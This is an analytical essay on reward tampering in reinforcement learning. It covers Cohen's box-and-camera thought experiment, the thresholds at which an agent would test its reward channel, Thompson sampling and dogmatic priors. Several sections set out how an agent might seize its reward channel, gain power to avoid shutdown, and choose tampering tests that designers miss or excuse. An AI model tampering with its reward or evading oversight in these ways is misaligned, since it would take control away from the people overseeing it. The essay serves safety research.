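# How exploration rules and approximate beliefs affect whether an agent tests its own reward channel

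## Two hypotheses about what reward is, and the test between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, along with its other observations. It tries to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. In most real settings, nobody tells the agent what the number stands for. It has to infer from experience what makes the reward go up, and more than one explanation may fit everything it has seen.

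Two hypotheses about reward matter especially for the safety of capable agents. Under the world-state hypothesis, reward depends on some state of the world that the designers care about, such as a clean floor or a cured patient. Under the signal hypothesis, reward is whatever number arrives, no matter what produced it. An agent that accepts the signal hypothesis has a reason to interfere with the number, which researchers call reward tampering or wireheading. The agent often cannot tell from past rewards which hypothesis is right, but it can sometimes find out by running an experiment.

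### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) introduced the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose the designers own a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. They want an agent to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and sends the result to the agent as its reward. The reward channel is the whole physical path from the box to the number in the agent's memory.

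Real measures of success tend to have flaws that an agent may exploit. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that assuming an infallible box removes this problem. Whatever still goes wrong must come from the path between the box and the agent.

The agent now has to work out where its reward comes from. One possibility, the world-state hypothesis, is that reward equals the number on the box, which reports the state of the world. Another, the signal hypothesis, is that reward equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls the corresponding models "distal" and "proximal", meaning far from and near to the agent's computation. Reward could also equal a number further along the channel, such as the output of the digit-reading program, but two hypotheses are enough to show the difficulty.

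The number on the box is *b*, the number the camera reads is *c*, and the reward in the agent's record is *r*. The world-state hypothesis is that *r* = *b*, and the signal hypothesis is that *r* = *c*. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, *b* = *c*, so both hypotheses predict the same record.

Bayes' rule shows how complete the tie is. It takes the probabilities an agent gave its hypotheses before seeing the data (the prior) and adjusts them according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data, which gives the posterior. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin does that one time in eight and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the posterior odds are 8 to 1 that the coin is two-headed.

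On days when *b* = *c*, the agent's rewards don't shift the balance between the two hypotheses, because both predict the reward equally well. Say the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the world-state hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 on each such day, so after ten thousand of them the odds are still 4 to 1. The balance depends wholly on the agent's initial beliefs, which is why one of the six assumptions in Cohen's argument for expecting tampering concerns that starting balance.

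To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent has to make *b* and *c* differ, because both hypotheses predict the same reward when *b* and *c* are equal. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen describes a simple test in which the agent puts a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it. The world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the signal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. In Cohen's setup, the camera reads the number on the paper and that reading becomes the reward, so the agent records a 1, which contradicts the world-state hypothesis. Cohen argues that the agent would then work to maximize the number its camera reads.

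*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. Putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera tampers with the input, since the digit-reading program still works as intended but receives a false picture. An agent that rewrote the program to output 1 would be tampering with the function. Either act could make *b* and *r* differ.

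The number the agent writes on the paper determines which kind of test it runs. If the signal hypothesis is true, a 1 is the best thing the agent could show the camera, because no reading is higher. Showing it is a tampering test, meaning an act that alters the signal without improving the world, distinguishes the hypotheses, and is also the best act if the signal hypothesis is true. If the agent writes 0.1 instead, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the signal hypothesis predicts 0.1, so the act distinguishes them just as well. But the agent has no reason to do this except to learn. Under the signal hypothesis, it receives less reward than it would by leaving the camera alone, and under the world-state hypothesis, it uses time that could have gone into improving the world. An act that is informative but best under neither hypothesis is a pure probe. Some exploration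 methods only try acts that might turn out to be best, so they could lead the agent to write 1 but not 0.1.

### Exploration and what it costs

Whether an agent runs such a test depends on how it explores, and researchers have mostly studied exploration through a simpler problem. In 1933 the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a stream of patients to cure the most people. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and learns about a lever only by pulling it.

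Exploration means taking an action partly for what it will teach. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the need for it with three levers. An agent has pulled levers 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and lever 3 only five times, with 2 successes. Lever 1 has the best average, so an agent that always chooses the lever with the best average will probably pull it forever. Lever 2 is almost certainly worse than lever 1, so there is no reason to keep testing it. But five pulls are too few to rule out lever 3, which still has about an 18 percent chance of being the best of the three under the posterior. If many pulls remain, it is worth trying lever 3 a few more times.

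The usual measure of how well an agent handles this is regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Suppose three levers pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with the worst one and wins twice. If it never explores, it may stay there, since it has no evidence in its own record that the others are better. Its regret is then 0.2 per pull on average, or about 200 over a thousand pulls.

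Pure probes exist in bandit problems too. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), by Russo and Van Roy, contains an example that the tutorial repeats. One of ten ordinary levers always pays 1, and the other nine pay nothing. An extra lever pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good lever. The extra lever never pays more than 0.5, so it is never the best lever, but a single pull of it always identifies the good one. For example, a payout of 0.05 means that lever 10 is the good one. An agent that tries the ordinary levers one after another wastes 4.5 pulls on average before it finds the good one, while an agent that begins with the extra lever has an average regret of about 0.85 and makes no further mistakes.

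The agent with the camera is in a similar position to the gambler, except that it is unsure whether the number that comes back is what it should maximize. In the bandit problem, the number that comes back is the reward by definition, and the gambler is unsure only which lever produces more of it. The agent's doubt about what the reward is makes it harder to say what an experiment would show.

### When a test can separate the hypotheses

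An act helps the agent distinguish the two hypotheses only if the reward record that follows has a different probability under each. The result of holding up the paper therefore depends on how the designers built the channel. If the record is whatever the camera reads, the result favors the signal hypothesis, as above.

Suppose instead that the designers install a guard that detects the paper and enters a reward of 0. This result is strong evidence against the signal hypothesis, which predicted 1. The plainest form of the world-state hypothesis was also wrong, since it predicted 0.4, but it can fit the result with the natural addition that the designers regard tampering as a bad thing to happen in the world. The test therefore favors the world-state hypothesis, and the agent learns that covering the camera does not increase its reward.

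The hosts of Hear This Idea raised with Cohen the idea of using this in training, by holding papers in front of the camera and flagging each case as a false reward. Cohen replied that the signal hypothesis could still fit everything the agent has seen if it became "reward is what the camera reads, unless the flag is up, in which case it is zero". This version is a little more complicated, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will find it a little less plausible. Cohen thought it might be possible to add enough complications that the agent stopped considering the signal hypothesis at all, and wanted to see others work out whether that is reasonable.

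So a guard rules out the crude signal hypothesis but leaves a subtler one standing. The subtler one differs from the world-state hypothesis only when the agent tampers in a way the guard fails to notice, which would be a more elaborate test of the same sort. A record that departs from the state of the world can refute the world-state hypothesis, but no record can refute the broadest signal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the channel delivers, because the channel delivered every number in the record. No arrangement of guards seems to remove this asymmetry. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

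This assumes that the agent treats its record as the reward, but it might treat the record as a measurement. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Formal models such as corrupt-reward decision processes allow the observed reward to differ from the true one. In one version of the world-state hypothesis, the state of the world is what counts, the record is only a reading of it, and a covered camera gives a false reading. This version and the signal hypothesis both predict a record of 1 when the paper goes up, so seeing the 1 does not change the agent's posterior. Walking around the camera to look at the box would not help either, because the agent would learn only what number the box displays, and it is unsure whether that number is what counts.

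In the extreme case, the true reward never affects anything the agent can observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with three states, worth 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in the state worth 1/2 and has two actions, "plus" and "minus". Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the state worth 1 and minus to the state worth 0, and under the other it is the reverse. The agent receives the same observation after every action, whichever state it is in.

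Under one hypothesis, the best policy is always to choose plus, and under the other it is always to choose minus. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible history, so the posterior stays equal to the prior whatever the agent does. With even odds, each action is worth 1/2 in expectation on every round. An agent that knew the truth would get 1/2 on the first round and 1 on every round after that. If a reward *t* rounds away is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, the totals are (1/2)/(1−γ) for the ignorant agent and 1/2 + γ/(1−γ) for the informed one. At γ = 0.9 these are 5 and 9.5. The ignorant agent loses half a point in expectation on every round after the first, even though it has made no mistake and nothing in the example is irreversible.

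Kosoy attributes the problem to rewards that attach to states with no observable difference between them, and distinguishes these from rewards that are merely hidden. For example, an agent might want to make paperclips inside a closed machine. It can open a shutter to look, but this disrupts the machinery and ruins the work. The reward is hidden most of the time, but the agent can still estimate it occasionally if it accepts the disruption. Kosoy proves that when reward depends on a state's observable consequences in a suitably well-behaved way, there is always an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of it.

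*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) surveys and extends partial monitoring, a general theory of learning under these conditions. In one of its examples, apple tasting, a seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten but then can't sell it. A seller who doesn't taste the apple may sell a rotten one and never find out. When the number of actions is finite, partial monitoring problems fall into four classes according to how fast regret must grow in the worst case. *Trivial* problems need no learning and have no regret. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes a problem as *easy* if the learner loses little by gathering information, *hard* if it loses a lot, and *hopeless* if no information can identify the best action.

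| Class | Growth of regret over *n* rounds | Rough size at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | none | 0 |
| Easy | √*n* | 1,000 |
| Hard | *n*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | *n* | 1,000,000 |

The sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Kosoy's example behaves like a hopeless problem, and so does the case of an agent that treats its record only as a measurement and has no other evidence about its goal. The plain box-and-camera setup looks much more like an easy problem, since testing with a sheet of paper loses the agent almost nothing. The comparison is loose because partial monitoring treats each round as a fresh start, whereas designers may switch off an agent that covers its camera.

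### Why exact posteriors are usually out of reach

So far the agent has had only two hypotheses, so it could update its posterior with a simple calculation. A working agent would have far more. Its beliefs about reward are linked to its beliefs about cameras, wiring, people and everything else that affects what will happen next, and Bayes' rule requires it to weigh each combination of these beliefs against all the others. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

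Some problems have a structure that makes exact updating practical. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who chooses each morning among 184,756 routes through a road network. If the commuter sees the travel time on each stretch of road, a short formula updates the posterior exactly, even with that many routes. If the only feedback is whether the whole trip was satisfactory, the formula no longer applies and exact updating becomes impractical. Exact updating is also impractical when the hypotheses are the possible settings of a neural network. In such cases designers replace the exact posterior with an approximate posterior, a distribution that is easier to compute and is meant to resemble the exact one. They might fit a bell curve around the most probable hypothesis, or train a few dozen networks on slightly altered data and treat them as a sample of the plausible hypotheses.

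These substitutes can work well. In the commuter problem with yes-or-no feedback, regret shrank toward zero under both approximations that Russo and colleagues simulated. Collections of as few as 30 neural networks performed very well, although smaller ones explored less and tended to settle too early on a poor choice. But in all these simulations the feedback was the reward, and nobody checked whether the approximation retained an odd hypothesis about where the reward came from.

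An agent general enough to think of covering its own camera would almost certainly depend on approximations too. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, observe that the known constructions of ideal general intelligence are intractable, and expect that tractable approximations to them are feasible but still undiscovered. An approximation might mishandle the signal hypothesis, since ordinary experience never makes it more or less probable. A crude posterior could therefore make the tampering test either less or more likely. A method that keeps only the leading hypothesis may drop the signal hypothesis, leaving the agent with nothing to test. A method that spreads its probability too widely may give the hypothesis more weight than the evidence warrants, making the sheet of paper seem worth trying.

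## The argument that a rational agent would run the test

Before asking how an approximate posterior changes an agent's behavior, it helps to know what an agent with an exact one would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would run a tampering test, come to accept the signal hypothesis, and then take control of its own reward channel. They reach this conclusion from six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the Hear This Idea interview:

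- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no large bias against the signal hypothesis.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- Some course of action open to it would give it control of the channel.
- It can outwit the people who try to stop it.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the test. The other two concern what it does afterwards. An agent that has accepted the signal hypothesis tries to keep its readings high for as long as possible. Cohen argues that crude tampering would be a poor way to do this, because people would notice and shut the agent down, and that it would do better to gain enough power that nobody could interfere. It would also have no natural stopping point, because it would use more resources even if they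 only cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. But none of this follows for an agent that starts out favoring the world-state hypothesis and never tests it.

### A worked example

A small example combines the assumptions about learning, bias and how much reward the agent gives up by testing. On each step, an agent can either do its job or hold a false reading in front of its camera. Doing its job earns a reward of 0.6 under both hypotheses, so the agent can't use that reward to tell them apart. Holding up the false reading is a tampering test. It takes one step and earns 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world-state hypothesis is true, so the agent learns which is true from a single try. The agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability *p*, and it has *H* steps left.

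If the agent never tests, it earns 0.6*H*. If it tests on the first step and the signal hypothesis is true, it goes on tampering and earns *H*. If the signal hypothesis is false, it loses one step's pay and goes back to work, for a total of 0.6(*H* − 1). The expected total from testing is therefore

*pH* + (1 − *p*) × 0.6(*H* − 1).

This is more than 0.6*H* when

*p* > 0.6 / (0.4*H* + 0.6).

The test is a bet. With probability *p*, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each of the *H* remaining steps, and otherwise it loses 0.6 once. It should take the bet when *H* is more than 1.5 times the odds against the signal hypothesis. Waiting doesn't help, because work teaches the agent nothing and each step of delay leaves fewer steps on which to collect the extra 0.4. A Bayes-optimal planner, which maximizes expected total reward and accounts for what each action will teach it, therefore either tests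 immediately or never tests.

With one step left, the agent tests only if *p* is above 0.6. The threshold falls to 0.13 with ten steps left, 0.0148 with a hundred and 0.0015 with a thousand. So an agent with a thousand steps left should run the test even if it is 99.8 percent sure that it will gain nothing. Seven steps are enough to justify the test at the odds used earlier for the box and camera, which were 4 to 1 against the signal hypothesis. The same thresholds apply to an agent that weights rewards by a discount factor γ, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of *H*, so a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a hundred steps.

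Cohen makes the same point without the formula. The agent shouldn't test if one hypothesis is a billion times more probable than the other and it cares only about its next five rewards. It should test if the two are comparably plausible, testing sacrifices little reward, and it will be acting for a long time. In the worked example, odds of a billion to one would justify a test only with more than 1.5 billion steps to go, or about 48 years at one step a second.

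### Agents that do not weigh learning this way

Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally about what to find out. Designers might build in this ability, or training might produce it by accident, because agents that learn efficiently collect more reward. But the ability is not inevitable, and Cohen has designed an agent that lacks it.

This pessimistic agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its past experience reasonably well. For each plan, it assumes that the worst hypothesis in the set for that plan is true, then picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the set includes both hypotheses from the worked example. The worst case is 0.6*H* for working throughout and 0.6(*H* − 1) for testing first, so the agent works on every step, no matter how many steps remain. With 1,000 steps left, it gives up a chance of 1,000 points because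 working throughout guarantees 600 points and testing first guarantees only 599.4.

An agent like this would have trouble learning anything new on its own. Cohen's design lets it hand control to a human mentor whenever all its options look bad, and it learns from what happens when the mentor acts. Cohen expects it to do at least as well as the mentor and probably better. The agent's safety depends on how many hypotheses it keeps. If it drops the world-state hypothesis, it has no reason to avoid tampering.

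Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, is another exception. A quantilizer imitates only the best of what a person might do, such as the top 10 percent by expected reward. If its model of the person gives tampering a one-in-a-million chance, this quantilizer can make tampering at most ten times as likely, or one in 100,000. It doesn't calculate whether a test would gain more reward than it loses, so a long future doesn't make it more likely to test.

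The protection weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective. In the interview, Cohen says that a good model of a person is always slightly uncertain in new situations, so it assigns small probabilities to many acts that no person would take. A quantilizer that draws on the best trillionth of its model can make a one-in-a-million act certain, and then it is simply an optimizer. Cohen has worked on an imitator that avoids this by leaving some probability unassigned when it is uncertain and requesting more demonstrations.

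The pessimistic agent is a deliberate design, but developers might build something like a quantilizer by accident. Cohen has noted that the common practice of keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its original imitation of human text is very similar to quantilization. How much this helps depends on how close developers keep the model to the original.

### How improbable the signal hypothesis can be

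Since ordinary experience never changes *p*, the value of *p* comes from the agent's prior. One standard prior, which Leike and Hutter describe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), favors simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the signal hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the world-state hypothesis, the odds against it are 1,024 to 1, and the test in the worked example is worth running only if more than 1,536 steps remain. With twenty extra bits, more than about 1.6 million steps must remain.

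For some agents the gap is probably very large. Cohen's example is an agent that has only played chess. The world-state hypothesis is that reward comes from winning, which is easy to state in terms of the board. The signal hypothesis has to include a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and evaluates who has won. This is so much more complicated that Cohen thinks a rational agent would never spend time on it. The agent would also struggle to run a test, because it can only move pieces.

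An agent that works with cameras, computers and people, by contrast, needs descriptions of these things to do its job, and once it has them, the signal hypothesis takes little extra effort to state. Cohen also expects developers to give many advanced agents a ready-made model of the world. The assumption only requires the agent to take the signal hypothesis seriously enough that a test is worthwhile if it gives up little reward, even if the agent doesn't favor that hypothesis.

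This part of the argument seems broadly right but is hard to apply to a particular agent. Cohen doesn't estimate how much more complicated the signal hypothesis would be for, say, an agent that runs a warehouse. Ten extra bits multiply the required number of steps by about a thousand, so a modest disagreement about complexity can reverse the conclusion. The argument is strongest for agents with very long horizons, because testing a hypothesis can be worthwhile for them even when they think it very unlikely.

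### What a test costs

The agent must also expect to lose little reward by running the test, whichever hypothesis is true. Cohen thinks this will usually be the case, because a highly intelligent agent can devise such a test. There may be many ways to make the signal stop matching the world without losing much reward, and designers would have to block all of them because the agent needs to find only one.

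The clearest exception is an agent with a short horizon. A one-step test uses a fifth of the remaining time for an agent with five steps left, but only a thousandth for an agent with a thousand. Cohen therefore regards agents that care only about the near future as much safer. They can still learn from all their past experience, because how far ahead an agent plans doesn't limit how far back it can learn from.

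Cohen would go further and seal the agent in a room with its human operator for each session, with the agent caring only about reward it receives before the door opens. Any influence it had on the outside world would then come too late to benefit it. But an agent that cares about the next hour might be able to stop the clock from ever signaling that the hour is over, if it can do so in an hour and a half. Designers would therefore have to consider how long the agent needs to break the clock rather than how long it needs to gain control of the world.

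The possibility of shutdown gives the agent another reason not to run the test. Suppose that if the world-state hypothesis is true, a failed test carries some risk that the designers switch the agent off, so that it earns nothing from then on. The table shows how large *p* must be for the test to increase the agent's expected reward.

| Steps left | No risk of shutdown | 1% risk | Certain shutdown |
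|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.0148 | 0.029 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.016 | 0.6 |

If shutdown is certain, testing first is worth *pH* and working is worth 0.6*H*, so the length of the future does not affect the choice. A 1 percent risk of shutdown matters more to an agent with a long future, because it has more to lose. With a thousand steps left, that risk raises the threshold about tenfold, and no number of steps can bring the threshold below 0.0148. The agent decides as if it had only a hundred steps left and ran no risk.

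Cohen's assumption therefore also requires a test that the agent's designers would miss or excuse, such as one that looks like an accident. A capable agent would look for such a test. Watching the channel more closely makes one harder to find, although Cohen doubts that people can rule out all of them.

Some agents cannot run a test at all. Cohen has described an agent that stops seeing its rewards at some point, knows this, and keeps trying to maximize the reward it would have received. From then on, no experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses. Cohen counts this as an infinitely expensive test, but accepts that the original argument would have been clearer if it had made separate assumptions about whether a test exists and what it costs.

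Such an agent has no reason to experiment, but it may still have a reason to tamper. It can only maximize its expected reward, averaged over the two hypotheses according to their probabilities. In the worked example, a step of tampering is worth *p* and a step of work is worth 0.6, so the agent tampers on every step if *p* is above 0.6 and on none otherwise, whatever the horizon. Cohen points out that a sufficiently capable agent might pursue both goals at once. In the box and camera example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and devote vast resources to raising the number on the box. The designers would get much of what they wanted, but the agent would never find out which goal was right.

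### A Bayes-optimal agent that never tests

An agent can fully satisfy the assumption about rational learning and still never run the test. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal planner that Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. But how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

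The proof starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always work". Leike and Hutter add a new hypothesis to the agent's ordinary beliefs. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves exactly as those beliefs predict until the agent first departs from the policy, after which its reward is 0 forever. They call this outcome hell, and they call a prior that gives the hypothesis enough weight a dogmatic prior. As long as the agent follows the policy, the new hypothesis and the ordinary beliefs predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can make hell seem less likely.

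Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof gives the hell hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). An agent that departs from the policy gets nothing under the hell hypothesis and at most 1 per step under its ordinary beliefs, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step on average. This is less than ε, so following the policy is the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects more than ε from it.

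In the worked example, always working yields a reward of 0.6 per step. With ε = 0.5, the agent gives the hell hypothesis a probability of 2/3, so a test is worth at most 1/3 per step. The agent will therefore work forever, even if its ordinary beliefs give the signal hypothesis a probability of 1. A longer future does not make the test more attractive, because hell would last just as long.

The problem extends beyond AIXI. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can leave an agent stuck on any lever that gives some reward in a bandit problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. The proof pairs each environment with a twin that is identical while the agent follows the policy but turns into hell if the agent deviates. It then shifts most of the prior weight to the twins. There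 is an important exception for environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake. If its planning horizon also grows without limit, a Bayes-optimal agent in such an environment eventually does as well as if it had known the true environment from the start.

A very short horizon also keeps the threat of hell from deterring an agent. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent that cares only about its next reward can succeed at prediction tasks where a dogmatic prior would trap a more farsighted agent. But a short horizon doesn't make an agent likely to run a tampering test, because most of the test's value also lies in the future.

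The theorem shows that an agent that plans rationally and has an open mind about the signal hypothesis is not guaranteed to test it. The agent must also believe that it will survive testing. The dogmatic agent may have no bias against the signal hypothesis, but it violates Cohen's assumption that the agent would lose little by testing. Leike and Hutter's result holds for any computable policy, including an extremely competent one that leaves the camera alone, even though Cohen has argued that dogmatism is generally bad for competence because an agent that dismisses reasonable possibilities will miss opportunities of every kind.

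A dogmatic prior is less promising as a way to make agents safe. Designers would need a competent policy before they could build the prior around it, and if they had one, they could simply run it. Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages in their proofs as unnatural, and offer the result as a warning about priors. A milder version could still arise naturally in an agent that knows what happens to machines caught tampering. The agent would have good reason to fear getting caught, but that fear would disappear if it found a test that nobody could detect.

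### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

The argument so far concerns an agent that tries to maximize reward and is unsure what reward is. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. During training, reward changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can may come to want trash in cans, but Turner sees no reason why it should also come to want the reward itself.

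Suppose this agent later finds the button that delivers its rewards. It can work out that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, but this gives it no reason to press, since nothing in its training taught it to value that. It even has a reason to refuse, because if it became a button presser, it would stop putting trash away, which is what it cares about now. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the most rewarding behavior, but the proofs require the agent to try everything. This agent can decline to press the button, which Turner compares to a person who knows what cocaine does and decides never to try it.

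A reader of Cohen's work made a similar point with the example of a monk. The monk can form the hypothesis that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and may be quite sure of it, but still declines the drug because it would replace their current goals with a craving for more. In the worked example, this agent would not use the threshold for *p* at all, because it already knows what it wants and does not want a high reading.

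The objection has limits. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but doesn't believe that AIXI resembles any real system trained by reinforcement learning. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly after reward, without using a model of the world to plan. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who says that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the designers would lose control of the channel either way.

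Cohen's reply is about tasks in which the agent has to discover its goal while performing them. For example, an agent might play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to learn what raises the score, and the rest to raise it. It can use expectations from earlier games, such as that shiny yellow discs are probably coins, but it must check them against the score. Whatever its motives, an agent that does this well treats the score as evidence about what it should be doing.

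In Hear This Idea, Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and asking only whether some observation plays the role of reward. If one does, the agent can interfere with it, and may wonder whether the observation itself is the goal. Cohen would describe Turner's trash collector as an agent convinced that reward comes from putting trash away. This description predicts the same behavior as Turner's, but Cohen thinks it makes it clearer that such conviction requires a very strong bias toward the world-state hypothesis, since past rewards fit the signal hypothesis equally well.

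They also disagree about what selection does. Turner points out that evolution selected people for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Similarly, selecting an agent for reward also selects it for whatever reliably goes along with reward, such as clean floors. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can work only from lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate the equivalent of a sperm bank in advance and train the agent to use it.

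Turner's argument shows that training with reward does not by itself make an agent want reward, so anyone who predicts a tampering test has to show that the agent is still using reward to work out its goal. Cohen's video game examples show that some useful tasks require this, which answers the claim that reward never becomes a target. But they don't show that the agent would be curious about anything outside the game. It might test many ideas about what raises the score without considering the machine that displays it.

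The monk example applies less well to agents that have to learn new tasks as they work. A monk's goals do not depend on any incoming signal, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar game has little information about its goal except the score. An agent that learned its values in training and receives no reward afterwards is more like the monk. Developers who want an agent to keep improving at unfamiliar work will have reason to keep rewarding it, which makes it more like the agent in Cohen's argument.

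## Theory with exact posteriors: Thompson sampling and optimism

A Bayes-optimal planner decides whether to test its reward channel by comparing every future it can foresee. This usually takes too much computation, so designers often give agents simpler exploration rules. Thompson sampling and optimism are two of the most common. Under either rule, the agent picks one hypothesis and does what would be best if it were true, without weighing the reward it gives up by testing against the reward the test could bring. It can therefore run a test that a Bayes-optimal planner with the same exact posterior would avoid, or skip one that the planner would run.

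In the worked example, as before, work earns 0.6 per step, and a false reading earns 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability *p* of 0.01. A Bayes-optimal planner with 100 steps left never runs the test, because *p* would have to be above 0.0148. With 1,000 steps left, it tests immediately. The planner needs at least 149 steps left for the test to be worthwhile.

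### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities that the posterior gives them.
2. Work out which action would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Take that action and observe the result.
4. Update the posterior and draw again.

The agent therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with the three levers described earlier, where the barely tested third lever had an 18 percent chance of being the best. Thompson sampling pulls the third lever 18 percent of the time, pulls the first 82 percent of the time, and almost never pulls the second. A cruder agent that sometimes picks a lever at random would waste as many of its random pulls on the second lever as it used on the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best.

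In the worked example, the agent draws the signal hypothesis on 1 percent of steps and runs the test on those steps. It works on the other 99 percent. It learns nothing about the two hypotheses by working, so the chance of a test stays at 1 percent on every step until the test happens. On average, the test comes on the hundredth step. The chance that it comes within the first *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10 percent for 10 steps, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. One test settles which hypothesis is true, and the agent then either tampers on every step or never tampers again.

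The probability that Thompson sampling tests on a given step doesn't depend on how many steps remain, even though a test on the last step has almost nothing to gain. The losses are small here. With 100 steps left, Thompson sampling earns 59.8 points in expectation, against 60 for an agent that only works. With 1,000 steps left, it earns 603.0, against 603.4 for the Bayes-optimal planner, which doesn't need a posterior sample that favors testing before it tests.

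The losses are much larger if a failed test leads to shutdown. When a failed test is certain to do so, a Bayes-optimal planner tests only if *p* is above 0.6. Thompson sampling still tests at a rate of 1 percent per step, because the agent plans as if the hypothesis it drew were true, and under the signal hypothesis testing does not lead to shutdown. If the world-state hypothesis is true, an agent with 1,000 steps left earns about 59 points on average before the designers switch it off, compared with the 600 it could have earned by working.

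A second weakness appears when there are many possible ways to tamper. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a gambler with one safe lever that always pays slightly less than 1 and *n* risky levers, one of which always pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Under every hypothesis, one of the risky levers is the best, so Thompson sampling never chooses the safe one. It tries about *n*/2 levers before it finds the winner. If the safe lever pays 0.99 and there are 100 risky ones, Thompson sampling loses about 50 points over 100 rounds, while a Bayes-optimal planner that discounts the future enough stays with the safe lever and loses 1.

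An agent could end up in this position if it were sure that some trick with its reward channel would give a reward of 1 but didn't know which one. Honest work would correspond to the safe lever. Thompson sampling would try one trick after another, even if honest work gave almost as much reward as the trick that succeeded.

### Keeping a draw for a whole horizon

Drawing a new hypothesis at every step can keep an agent from finishing an experiment that takes many steps. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor and does not know which end has a reward. If the agent draws again at every step, it keeps changing direction and is extremely unlikely to reach either end in a reasonable time. It does much better if it draws once and walks all the way to one end.

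Leike and colleagues use the same solution in their version of Thompson sampling, which is meant for almost any kind of environment. The agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contains nearly all the weight the agent gives to future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, 99 percent of the weight falls within the next 459 steps. In the version they analyze, the horizon covers a slightly larger share of the weight with each draw, so the periods grow longer.

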